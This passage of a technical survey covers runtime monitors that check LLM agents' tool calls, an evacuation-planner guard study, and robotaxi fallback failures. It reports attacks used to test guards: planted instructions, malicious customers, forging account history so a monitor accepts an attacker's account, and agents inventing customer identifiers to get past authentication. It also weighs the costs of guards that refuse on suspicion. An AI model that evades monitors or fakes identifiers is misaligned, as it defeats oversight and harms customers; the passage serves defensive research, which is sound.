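The proof is an induction like the one for the car's switching rule. The run starts with the empty sequence, which is in L. A blocked call leaves the sequence unchanged, and the monitor releases a call only if the extended sequence is still in L. The car needed a verified fallback to stay safe after the switch, but here the fallback is to do nothing, which always works because L is prefix-closed.

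The second assumption fails easily when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose a customer may receive only one refund and the agent requests two together. If the guard checks both requests before either is complete, each looks like the customer's first refund. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by recording a reservation before the tool runs, so the guard checks the second request against the first even while the first is in progress.

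The fourth assumption rules out fail-open behavior. It also means the proof does not cover tools outside the guard's control, such as a program that the agent can start without going through the wrapper.

### Rejected attempts and completed effects

A blocked request belongs in the audit record even though it had no effect. Confusing blocked requests with executed ones can permanently stop an agent. For example, if a monitor checks the rule "the agent never requests remediation without approval", one unapproved request makes its verdict permanently false, even if the guard blocks the request. A guard that acts on this verdict will then reject every later request, including properly approved ones.

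Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour. It can be appropriate if an attempted violation is reason to abort the task. Otherwise, the monitor should evaluate the rule afresh for the current request, as the Reelay monitor does. The agent can then obtain approval and try again, while a separate monitor keeps a record of the earlier attempt.

Resetting the monitor after each rejection would erase history that later decisions depend on. The agent would lose valid approvals, and the monitor might lose the record that somebody had revoked one.

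### Tests with one monitor, two or none

Ferrando ran seven scripted workflows, without a language model, under four configurations. Each configuration involved 34 tool requests, 6 unsafe and 28 safe.

| Monitors in use | Unsafe requests that went through, out of 6 | Safe requests stopped, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor only | 2 | 0 |
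| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to an unapproved address and a secret report that the application had wrongly labelled as public. The report monitor missed a remediation without approval and one with a stale approval. Each monitor caught the violations that the other missed. In the workflows that continued after a rejection, the guard allowed a later public report.

A second experiment changed what the temporal monitor could observe. Approvals came from local tools, and reports went out through MCP. Each report needed approval for its own incident. Of the 8 report requests, 6 were unsafe.

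| Temporal monitor's view | Unsafe reports executed (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and reports, by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident's identity | 1 | 0 |
| Reports only | 0 | 2 |

When the incident's identity was left out, approval for incident A also allowed a report about incident B. When the approval events were hidden, the guard blocked both legitimate reports. It also allowed no unsafe reports, so this useless guard would have had a perfect score on a test that counted only violations.

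These small constructed tests show that the parts work together on cases designed for them, but they give little evidence of how often real agents make unsafe requests or how many valid requests the guard would block. Ferrando also ran four workflows with a small language model choosing the actions, but only once each. No monitor failed or timed out in the joint tests, so those tests do not compare fail-open with fail-closed. In further checks of the monitor, using 35 cases with different ages of approval and checkpoint, Reelay permitted remediation exactly when both ages were within their limits.

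### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a guard that steps in earlier. Its system, Agent-C, by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks a call as part of the process that generates it. A typical rule is that the agent must authenticate a customer before it reads that customer's order. The check has four steps:

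1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts the rule needs, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rule into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether some continuation of the trace satisfies the rule.
4. If so, Agent-C releases the call. If not, it discards the call and makes the model generate another.

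With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the text and continue from there. Commercial providers do not give it the access this requires, so it must request a whole new response from their models. When the attempts run out, it adds an error message to the conversation instead of executing a forbidden call.

Agent-C handles two kinds of unknown in opposite ways. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. When the agent opens a file, it is not yet known whether the agent will comply, but Agent-C fails open and releases the call because the agent can still close the file later. If the solver reaches no answer within its two-minute limit, Agent-C fails closed and discards the call, because it releases a call only on a positive answer.

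The first choice means that Agent-C cannot ensure that the file is closed. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error status without closing the file. The proof that sessions comply with the rules covers only those that end normally.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Every session with Agent-C followed the rules, as designed. On ordinary shop tasks, Agent-C raised the share completed within the rules from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025. Part of the gain may arise because the measure counts a task as failed when an unguarded agent completes it by breaking a rule. In 17 shop tasks with a malicious customer, the Claude model did the intended harm in 5 without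 Agent-C and in none with it.

The guard also made the agent slower. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. Tool calls can be held, but holding them makes the customer wait.

### Missing approvals and times in benchmarks

Checking rules about approval and freshness requires data that record approvals and times. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such data in recorded runs from existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can mislead an agent, and STAC, which contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. Kekatos and colleagues replayed the records through MonPoly, a monitor for timed rules that can also compare data such as names and account numbers. No agent was running, so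 the study shows which calls a guard would have flagged but not how an agent would have reacted.

The five general rules require approval before risky actions such as deleting data or transferring money. The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks and 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless runs, which would be far too many for a guard that blocks calls.

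The main reason is that the records contain almost no approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs and in 6 of the 483 STAC attacks. Without recorded approvals, a monitor enforcing "no transfer without approval" flags every transfer, legitimate or malicious. Ferrando's test with hidden approvals had the same problem. Neither benchmark records times, so nobody can use them to test a rule that requires recent approval. To show that MonPoly can handle such rules, Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs. On these logs, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after consent.

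In AgentDojo, the user states the task in a single message and then has no opportunity to approve anything, so better record-keeping alone would not solve this problem. In τ-bench, the user and the agent hold a conversation, and 52.5 per cent of the recorded runs contain permission from the user before a call that changes data. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks with a real opportunity for approval, and a record of twelve fields per event, including the time, the affected object and an identifier for the approval.

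More specific rules work better where the records do contain useful history. One rule for banking tasks flags a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

However, an attacker can forge this history. Adding one line that looked like an account entry made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94 per cent of the banking runs it had flagged. No tested forgery worked once the monitor used only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made, though an attacker who controls the account system could still defeat it. Both versions had the same detection and false-alarm rates, so a test without an attacker would not have distinguished them.

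### What agents do after a block

Agents often fail to finish a task after a guard blocks one of their calls. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. When the guard's message stated only that a call had not gone through, the agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5 per cent of cases. Naming the violated rule and adding a hint raised this to 9.1 per cent. Many of the other actions could not be completed because the policy forbids them outright, so the low rates are partly due to the guard working as intended.

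Overall task success fell slightly, from 72.7 per cent without a guard to 70.9 per cent with hints. It fell much further on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. LeanGuard cut the success of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Success on harmless telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, stayed at about 75 per cent. Blocking by default thus lowers task success more when more legitimate tasks need the blocked actions.

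Sah and colleagues report worse results for their language-model verifier on τ-bench. It intervened in up to 94 per cent of episodes, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they completed the task in at most 21 per cent of episodes. In many violations, the agents used invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study. Agent-C's better results on the same benchmark suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the guard and the model.

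### When blocking leaves an operation half-finished

If an agent stops after the guard blocks a tool call, its earlier actions are not undone. In one of Ferrando's runs, the guard allowed the remediation and then blocked a report that contained a secret, so the system had changed but nobody outside had received a report. This is probably tolerable, because the agent can send a corrected report later.

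Other operations are dangerous to interrupt. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent removes an old configuration and then activates its replacement. If the guard blocks the activation, the system has neither configuration. A requirement to do both steps or neither is not prefix-closed, because completing both satisfies it but stopping after the removal violates it. Ferrando's proof therefore does not cover this requirement.

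The guard should therefore check before the removal whether the agent will be able to finish. This is the agent's version of the recoverable set. Suppose the removal and the activation each need an approval from the last 6 steps, counted as in Ferrando's example. If the agent requests the removal at step 5, the guard permits it. The removal completes at step 6, and the agent requests the activation at step 7, when the approval is too old. To leave time for the activation, the guard must refuse the removal after step 4. If the agent might make another call in between, the guard must refuse the removal after step 2. Alternatively, one approval could cover the whole operation.

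The order of the calls matters too. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking with a refundable flight reservation, a hotel that charges a cancellation fee, and an irreversible confirmation email. If the hotel booking fails after the email is sent, the customer has received a false confirmation. The Atomix software can hold back irreversible effects such as the email until the rest of the booking is settled. *Cordon* (2026) also groups an agent's calls into transactions, and it either rejects calls whose effects cannot be described or records them as violations. Only rejection protects a half-finished operation, because recording a violation does not stop the call.

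Sometimes the guard has no way to tell how far an operation got. If a payment request times out, the payment may have failed, may have gone through or may still be in progress. Zhu and colleagues point out that repeating the request may pay twice, while stopping may leave a legitimate bill unpaid. A query that finds no payment does not show that the request failed, because it may still be on its way. Repeating the request is safe as long as the provider still has a record of the first one and recognises the second as a copy. LeanGuard keeps its reservation while the outcome is unknown, which prevents a second payment but does not establish whether the first succeeded.

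Zhu and colleagues' method keeps a list of all the states that fit the evidence and excludes actions that would cause a new violation in any of them. Within these limits, a planner can suggest making a query, waiting, safely repeating an action or working on another part of the task. In a simulated test with two language models, the agents reached a confirmed safe completion in 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice and in 9 of 58 without it. The planner had a complete description of how the simulated services could behave, which engineers rarely have for real ones. In a separate test without language models, three simpler strategies each completed 28 of 37 tasks, as many as the planner.

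Undoing the completed steps is another option, but it may not reverse every effect. For example, deleting a record does not recall an email about it. The reversal is also a tool call, so it can fail or time out, and it has to pass the guard. If the approval has expired, a fail-closed guard may block the call that would restore the old configuration. Engineers should therefore authorise the reversal together with the original operation, and name a person to take over if neither finishing nor undoing is possible.

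## A simulated casualty-evacuation planner that refuses on suspicion

Some rules for agents depend on what a text says, and a simple check of free text can often only suggest whether a rule has been broken. The guard then has to refuse on suspicion or pass the case to a person. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) compares these two responses for a simulated agent that plans the evacuation of military casualties. The agent chooses landing zones, requests flight clearance and sends casualty records to medical facilities. It acts only through tool calls, so the guard can hold each one.

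### A violation spread over four calls

The main example concerns the protective marking of medical aircraft. An aircraft that flies under this marking must not carry anything outside its medical function. The agent makes four calls:

1. It requests the marking for a flight.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It amends the cargo list. The structured field still reads "cargo", but the text beside it mentions ammunition.
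4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each call looks acceptable on its own. To refuse the fourth, the guard has to know where the aircraft is, remember the marking and read the text. It uses three monitors:

- The location monitor works on a map of both places and computer systems. It checks, for example, that a landing zone is at least 4 kilometres from a threat unless terrain hides it, and that no open data channel leads from a casualty record to an unauthorised partner.
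- The timing monitor checks rules about the past. For an urgent casualty, for example, the aircraft must launch within an hour of the casualty report.
- The text monitor looks for an official classification marking, which settles what a record contains. If there is none, it compares the text with a fixed list of words that suggest personal details or military materiel.

Labels prepared in advance cannot replace the text monitor. When the team supplied correct labels but removed this monitor, three of nine attacks still succeeded, partly because nobody can label a summary that the agent has not written yet.

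The team also ran the timing rules on MonPoly, the monitor from the benchmark study in the previous section. MonPoly found violations at the same six points as the team's own program. The other two monitors have only the team's own implementations. The three monitors together took about 5 microseconds per event, so late verdicts are not a concern here.

### Four verdicts, and the worst one wins

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts, here in order from best to worst:

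satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, violated

The guard adopts the worst verdict it receives, so a single "violated" makes the combined verdict "violated". If the location and timing monitors return "satisfied" and the text monitor returns "presumably violated", the combined verdict is "presumably violated".

The four names come from RV-LTL, where "presumably" means that later events could still change the verdict. Here it means that a heuristic made the judgement. Waiting doesn't resolve this kind of doubt, but better evidence or a more careful reader might.

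Kekatos and colleagues use only rules about the past and the current state, which have an answer at every call, so no verdict depends on future events. These rules cannot express a requirement such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". If such requirements were added, every verdict would need two labels, one for whether future events could change it and one for how reliable the evidence is.

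The guard has to weaken any verdict that rests on a guess before it takes the worst verdict. In one test attack, a casualty record has no official marking, and only the word list identifies it. MonPoly, which returns only true or false, reports a definite violation of a timing rule. But the rule applies only if the word list is right, so the combined verdict is "presumably violated". Without the weakening step, the combined verdict would be a definite violation.

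Somebody also has to decide which checks are heuristic. If a rule needs judgement but engineers treat it as one that code can settle, the guard returns a definite verdict and nobody reviews it. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had four language models sort the conditions in rules by whether code can settle them or they need judgement. For the rules of an operational agent, the models wrongly assigned between 29 and 71 per cent of the judgement conditions to code. These figures are rough, because there were only 24 such conditions and a language model supplied the reference answers, but they suggest that engineers should not leave the sorting to a single model.

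The evacuation guard treats any condition about an object without a known location as false, so that a record that does not exist yet is never "outside its permitted area". This convention could make the ammunition rule fail open. The rule applies only once the aircraft is beyond the front line, so if the aircraft's position were missing, the rule would not apply and the guard would report "satisfied". If a clearance is missing, however, the guard refuses the launch.

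### Trying each call on a copy

The guard tests every call before it takes effect:

1. It applies the call to a copy of the simulated world.
2. The monitors check the resulting state.
3. The guard undoes the change.
4. If the combined verdict allows the call, the guard carries it out in the actual simulation.

This lets the guard refuse a call that does no harm by itself but makes harm possible. For instance, opening a data channel to a partner moves no record, but the monitor finds on the copy that a casualty record could then reach that partner, so the guard refuses the call.

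The trial resembles the one-step prediction for the braking car, except that the simulator is an exact model of its own world. A real system may differ from the copy and may change between the trial and the real call. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the effect of such changes on a database with scripted operations, such as deleting files and granting access. When another program altered the data between the check and the write, 45.5 per cent of the operations had an unsafe result, the same share as with no check. No unsafe writes occurred when the database tested the safety condition as part of the write. A real evacuation guard would need a similar link between its last check and the action.

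### Escalating a suspicion or refusing it

Kekatos and colleagues compared two policies for the verdict "presumably violated". The guard passes the call to an operator under the default policy and refuses it under the precautionary policy. It refuses definite violations under both. The table shows the results for nine attacks and nine harmless runs.

| Guard | Successful attacks | Harmless runs with a refusal |
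|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Any single monitor | 7 | 0 |
| Best pair of monitors | 3 | 0 |
| All three, suspicions go to an operator | 1 | 0 |
| All three, suspicions refused | 0 | 0 |
| Simple guard that checks each call alone | 6 | 3 |

The policies differ on only one attack, the record without an official marking. The test had no operator and counted an escalated call as a successful attack, so the 11 per cent success rate assumes that the operator would have approved the call. An attentive operator could have reduced the rate to zero.

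But people often approve such requests without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, while the company's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

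Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so an officer deciding about a casualty record might be more careful. Users of the product rejected only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Escalation is probably most useful when it is rare and the operator receives enough context to judge the case.

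In the table, the precautionary policy refused none of the nine harmless runs, but nine runs are very few, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true refusal rate extends from 0 to 29.9 per cent. The same interval applies to the attacks. A second set of runs, about military supply convoys, gave identical results, but the team deliberately modelled it on the first, so it adds little evidence about the rates.

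For a larger test, software generated 400 scenarios for each of the two settings. It varied details such as distances, open data channels and the timing of approvals, and inserted harmless calls at random. The guard with the precautionary policy missed no attacks and refused no harmless runs. The intervals are 0 to 1.8 per cent for missed attacks and 0 to 2.0 per cent for false refusals, but they apply only to variations of the team's seven scenario types, not to new kinds of attack.

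The generated runs also exposed a fault, which the team then repaired. The guard had refused all 33 harmless runs in which the agent opened a permitted data channel with a valid approval. The guard had scored perfectly on the hand-written runs, which had not revealed the fault, even though it would have wrongly refused this action every time.

Neither test measures how often the word list would raise a false suspicion in real documents. For example, a note that a patient was injured by exploding ammunition might match the words for military materiel. An attacker can also get past the list by choosing other words, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest replacing the list with a classifier that has a known error rate, which would require no change to the rest of the guard.

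### What precaution costs in other guards

Rules that work well on the team's own scenarios can be far too strict elsewhere. The general approval rules in the earlier benchmark study flagged almost a third of all harmless runs, and 79.2 per cent of the harmless runs in banking tasks. Kekatos and colleagues consider these rules suitable only for choosing runs for a person to review.

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for a shell-command guard to handle suspicious commands. Fixed heuristics sort each command into "allow", "warn" or "deny". One version of the guard refuses every "warn" command. The other refuses those with strong evidence of danger and sends the rest to a language model, which refuses if it is unsure.

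| Treatment of "warn" | Dangerous commands blocked (of 220) | Safe commands blocked (of 329) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 167 | 6 | 0.34 ms |
| Send unclear cases to a language model | 167 | 3 | 2.32 ms |

So the stricter version caught nothing extra. In a separate set of 300 harmless tasks, it refused 7 commands, while the version with the language model refused 1. The difference in the main test comes from only three commands and could be due to chance. But the second opinion added little work, because the model had to judge only 23 of the 549 commands. The evacuation guard could use a similar step between the word list and the operator.

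Cruder grounds for suspicion cause many more needless refusals. In database tests by Zheng and colleagues, one guard refused whenever anything in the system had changed since the agent last read the data, and another refused whenever the record in question had changed. When the change was harmless, the first guard still blocked every operation and the second blocked 80 per cent. A third guard rechecked the conditions for the operation, such as a valid approval, and blocked none of these operations. All three prevented every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered.

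The cruder guards did better in five further cases, where the stated conditions didn't cover the danger. For example, an approval had expired, but no condition mentioned expiry. Each of the cruder guards stopped three of the five cases, while the precise guard stopped none. Refusing on suspicion can therefore catch dangers that no rule covers, but here it also stopped most of the harmless operations.

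### Four hundred missions with a scripted planner

Kekatos and colleagues also tested what happens after a refusal. In 400 simulated episodes, a scripted planner tried to get an urgent casualty's record to a medical facility as quickly as possible. It knew the travel times but not the rules for sharing records. If the guard refused a call because of the location, the planner tried the next facility. If an approval was missing, it requested one and tried again.

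| Result | Without guard | With guard | 95% interval with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0% | 0 to 1.0% |
| Episodes with a delivery | 100% | 85.0% | 81.2 to 88.2% |

In 308 episodes, the guard refused at least one call. The planner still delivered the record within the rules in 248 of them (80.5 per cent). Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. The guarantee holds only if every relevant tool call passes through the guard and the agent cannot forge approvals.

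The planner gave up in the other 60 episodes because it could not reach any permitted facility. Kekatos and colleagues accept these failures in exchange for the guarantee. Refusing protected the record, but the casualty needed urgent care, and a facility that never receives the record may treat the patient less well. The guard has no rule about reaching care, so nothing makes it look for another solution. It should pass such a case to someone authorized to release the record or arrange another facility.

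The text monitor could identify every protected record with certainty, so no presumptive verdict arose in these episodes and both policies gave the same results. The 15-point drop in deliveries therefore comes from enforcing definite rules, and these episodes don't show how refusing on suspicion would affect deliveries.

The recovery rate also depends on the planner always understanding why the guard refused. Language models do this less reliably, but clear messages help. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models with different messages after a block, in situations where no retry was safe. The models retried in 48.2 per cent of cases when told only that the data had changed and given a possibly outdated copy, compared with 1.6 per cent when told which condition had failed and its current value.

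### A small language model as the planner

In another trial, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the scripted planner with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model run on a local computer. In half the episodes, they planted an instruction meant to make the model break the rules. Each row of the table covers 12 episodes without the guard and 12 with it.

| Episodes | Violations without guard | Violations with guard | Refused calls per episode with guard |
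|---|---|---|---|
| With planted instruction | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
| Without planted instruction | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

The trial shows that the guard can handle calls from a real language model, but it had only 12 episodes per condition, so the true violation rate with the guard could be as high as 24.2 per cent. A larger model might also behave quite differently.

The guard refused almost twice as many calls in the episodes without a planted instruction as in those with one, although only one of the 12 unguarded runs without a planted instruction had led to a violation. The model could revise its plan after each refusal, so the missions did not necessarily fail. But Kekatos and colleagues do not report how many guarded episodes ended in a delivery, or how many refusals rested on a presumptive verdict.

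## Robotaxis that stopped or pulled over when unsure

The evacuation guard worked in a simulation, but robotaxis use their fallbacks in city traffic. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over after a collision and dragged an injured woman along the road. In December 2025 Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights in the same city and blocked streets. These events test a rule that many guards follow, which is to stop when a verdict is unknown. There is no evidence that either company used the temporal-logic monitors described here, so the events don't test those monitors.

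### What "minimal risk condition" means

Robotaxi companies use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that their fallbacks aim to reach. SAE, an engineering society, defines the term in J3016, its vocabulary of automated driving. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains that it means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

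Cruise (2024) published an investigation that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. It shows how one company put the term into practice. Cruise ranked faults in its cars on five levels, and the upper three led to a stop:

- At level 3, the car pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road.
- At level 4, it slows down gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as junctions.
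- At level 5, it stops quickly in its lane.

The responses are graded, like the SLOW and HALT commands for the taxiing aircraft, but the levels depend only on what the car can still do, not on who is near or under it. A separate protocol covered collisions.

The term also appears in regulation. Cruise promised to report more data on minimal risk conditions when it offered to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides.

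J3016's definition covers the stopped state but not the manoeuvre that leads to it. In the Cruise collision, the manoeuvre did the additional harm.

### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal, then fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The table follows Exponent's reconstruction, with times measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

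| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph (35 km/h). The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres from the later point of impact. |
| −0.3 | The software correctly identifies her as a pedestrian for the last time. |
| −0.25 | The software starts braking because something occupies the space ahead. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). The software registers a side impact. |
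| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with the woman underneath. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

During the second movement, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Exponent calculates that a braking command at the moment she landed in the lane would have prevented the car from touching her. The software gave the command half a second later.

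After a collision, the software's response depended on what the car had hit and where. As a precaution, the software treated anything other than a large object or motor vehicle as a person, so Exponent concludes that losing track of the woman's identity made no difference to what the car did next.

The error came from the collision's location, which the software estimated from tracking data recorded just before the impact. At that point the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but a side impact counted as less severe, so it tried to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

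The published part of the collision protocol lists four possible impact locations (front, rear, left and right) but no "unknown". A single visible leg was weak evidence for choosing one of the four. If the software had treated both a frontal and a side impact as possible and prepared for the more severe, the car would have stayed where it was. The evacuation guard handles conflicting verdicts this way, by adopting the worst one.

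The car never recognised that somebody was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It stopped because her body was resisting its movement, which disrupted the wheel speeds. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Exponent describes an immediate stop, while Koopman points out that this mode slows the car gradually. The timing supports Koopman, because stopping from at most 7.7 mph in three seconds takes a deceleration of no more than about 1.1 m/s², roughly a quarter of the average after the first impact.

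### What the monitor has to know before the car pulls over

Pulling over is safe only if nobody is in the car's path or underneath it. In the terms of the braking example, a state with a person under the car is not recoverable by pulling over. Standing still would at least have avoided the dragging. A monitor that chooses between these fallbacks must check the preconditions of each, and the side of the impact was a poor indication of whether anybody was under the car.

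A guard could apply this rule to every command:

drive implies (H[0,1800] no impact or clear)

"Drive" means any command other than braking to a stop and staying there. The middle part means no impact has occurred in the last 1,800 seconds. "Clear" means a check since the last impact has confirmed that nobody is under the car or in its path.

At 1.83 seconds, the car had registered an impact, but nothing had confirmed that the space underneath it was clear. The correct verdict was therefore "unknown", and the guard should have kept the brakes on.

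The result depends on how engineers define "clear". If it had meant only that the software was tracking no person nearby, the car would have satisfied the rule and the guard would have let it drive. An empty list of tracked objects should count as "unknown" for any area the sensors cannot observe.

The length of the window matters too. Emergency responders arrived about eight minutes after the collision and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed the woman. With a one-minute window, the rule would have allowed the car to move well before they arrived. The half-hour window is only an example, and a car in a harmless collision could leave earlier once someone confirmed that it was clear.

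### Waiting for a person to confirm

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging. The wait might have been short, because remote staff had a connection within five seconds of the impact. By then the car was already pulling over, having moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

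A remote operator can also be wrong. One operator later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet, yet Cruise first rated the event as a minor collision because its remote staff had described it that way. An operator who only had to approve a pullover might have approved this one, so it would be safer to ask whether anybody could be under the car.

Koopman thinks the designers may have had the car clear the lane quickly instead of waiting because Cruise had faced intense criticism when its cars stopped and blocked traffic on earlier occasions. He still considers a brief wait justified after a collision, regardless of public pressure.

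### The suspension, the recall and the fines

On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars commercially. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the department stated that the cars were not safe for public operation, because the pullover had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the pullover. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had probably tried to show officials the full video, but that connection problems interfered and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

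In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. NHTSA (2023), the federal road safety agency, describes the fault as a collision system that might wrongly move a car to the side of the road after a crash. The recall addressed the fallback itself, whereas the later financial penalties concerned what Cruise had told the authorities:

- In June 2024 it agreed to pay the Public Utilities Commission $112,500 for withholding information for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024).
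- In September 2024 it accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, as Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported.
- In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the agreement, which defers prosecution for three years on certain conditions.

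Cruise stated that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new software, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). NHTSA closed the investigation partly because Cruise had by then ceased operations. The repaired fallback has therefore seen little use on the road.

The same document reports only five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, too few to calibrate the kind of statistical monitor described earlier. Engineers have to work out the preconditions for such rare events through analysis and staged tests.

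### Dark traffic lights and a queue for remote help

Waymo's cars asked people for confirmation, and in December 2025 too many asked at once. On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

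Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked during smaller outages.

That Saturday, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation came in a burst that created a backlog. Some answers were late, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets. When city officials asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

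The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal. But Waymo does not report how many requests there were, how long the cars waited or how many of them blocked traffic, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the fallback failed. The videos are not enough to calculate it either, because a stopped car may have been stuck in traffic instead of waiting for an answer.

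### Why a fallback can fail when many cars use it

Stopping to ask for help is reasonable for a single car that is unsure at a dark junction. It works if somebody answers soon and other vehicles can get past while it waits. In a fleet, both conditions depend on what the other cars are doing.

A company can normally plan for a few requests for help at a time. Suppose it has 500 cars, and each needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, 5 cars need help at any moment, and the chance that more than 15 do is below 1 in 10,000. A power cut makes many cars unsure for the same reason at the same time, so their requests are no longer independent.

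Even a modest overload then leads to long waits. If remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes about 5 minutes to reach an operator. In this illustrative case, staff answer most requests but still leave many cars in the road.

Waiting cars can also make the remaining fallbacks harder to use. In Stanford CIS's account of the outage, some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars might have had to move first. Remote staff who treat each car as independent, for example by answering requests in order of arrival, could clear a car to proceed while the one in front of it is still waiting.

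Pulling over has a similar limit. If ten cars look for a place to stop on a street with four free spaces, a guard that checks one car at a time would approve all ten plans, because each is sound by itself, but only four cars could carry theirs out.

### A deadline for the answer

A suitable rule for an hour of operation gives every request a deadline of 60 seconds, in the same form as the request rule at the beginning:

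G[0,3600](request implies F[0,60] answer)

When a robotaxi sends a request, the monitor's missing observation is the reply. If no reply comes, the monitor's verdict on that request stays "unknown" for a minute, and the car may be blocking a junction during that time.

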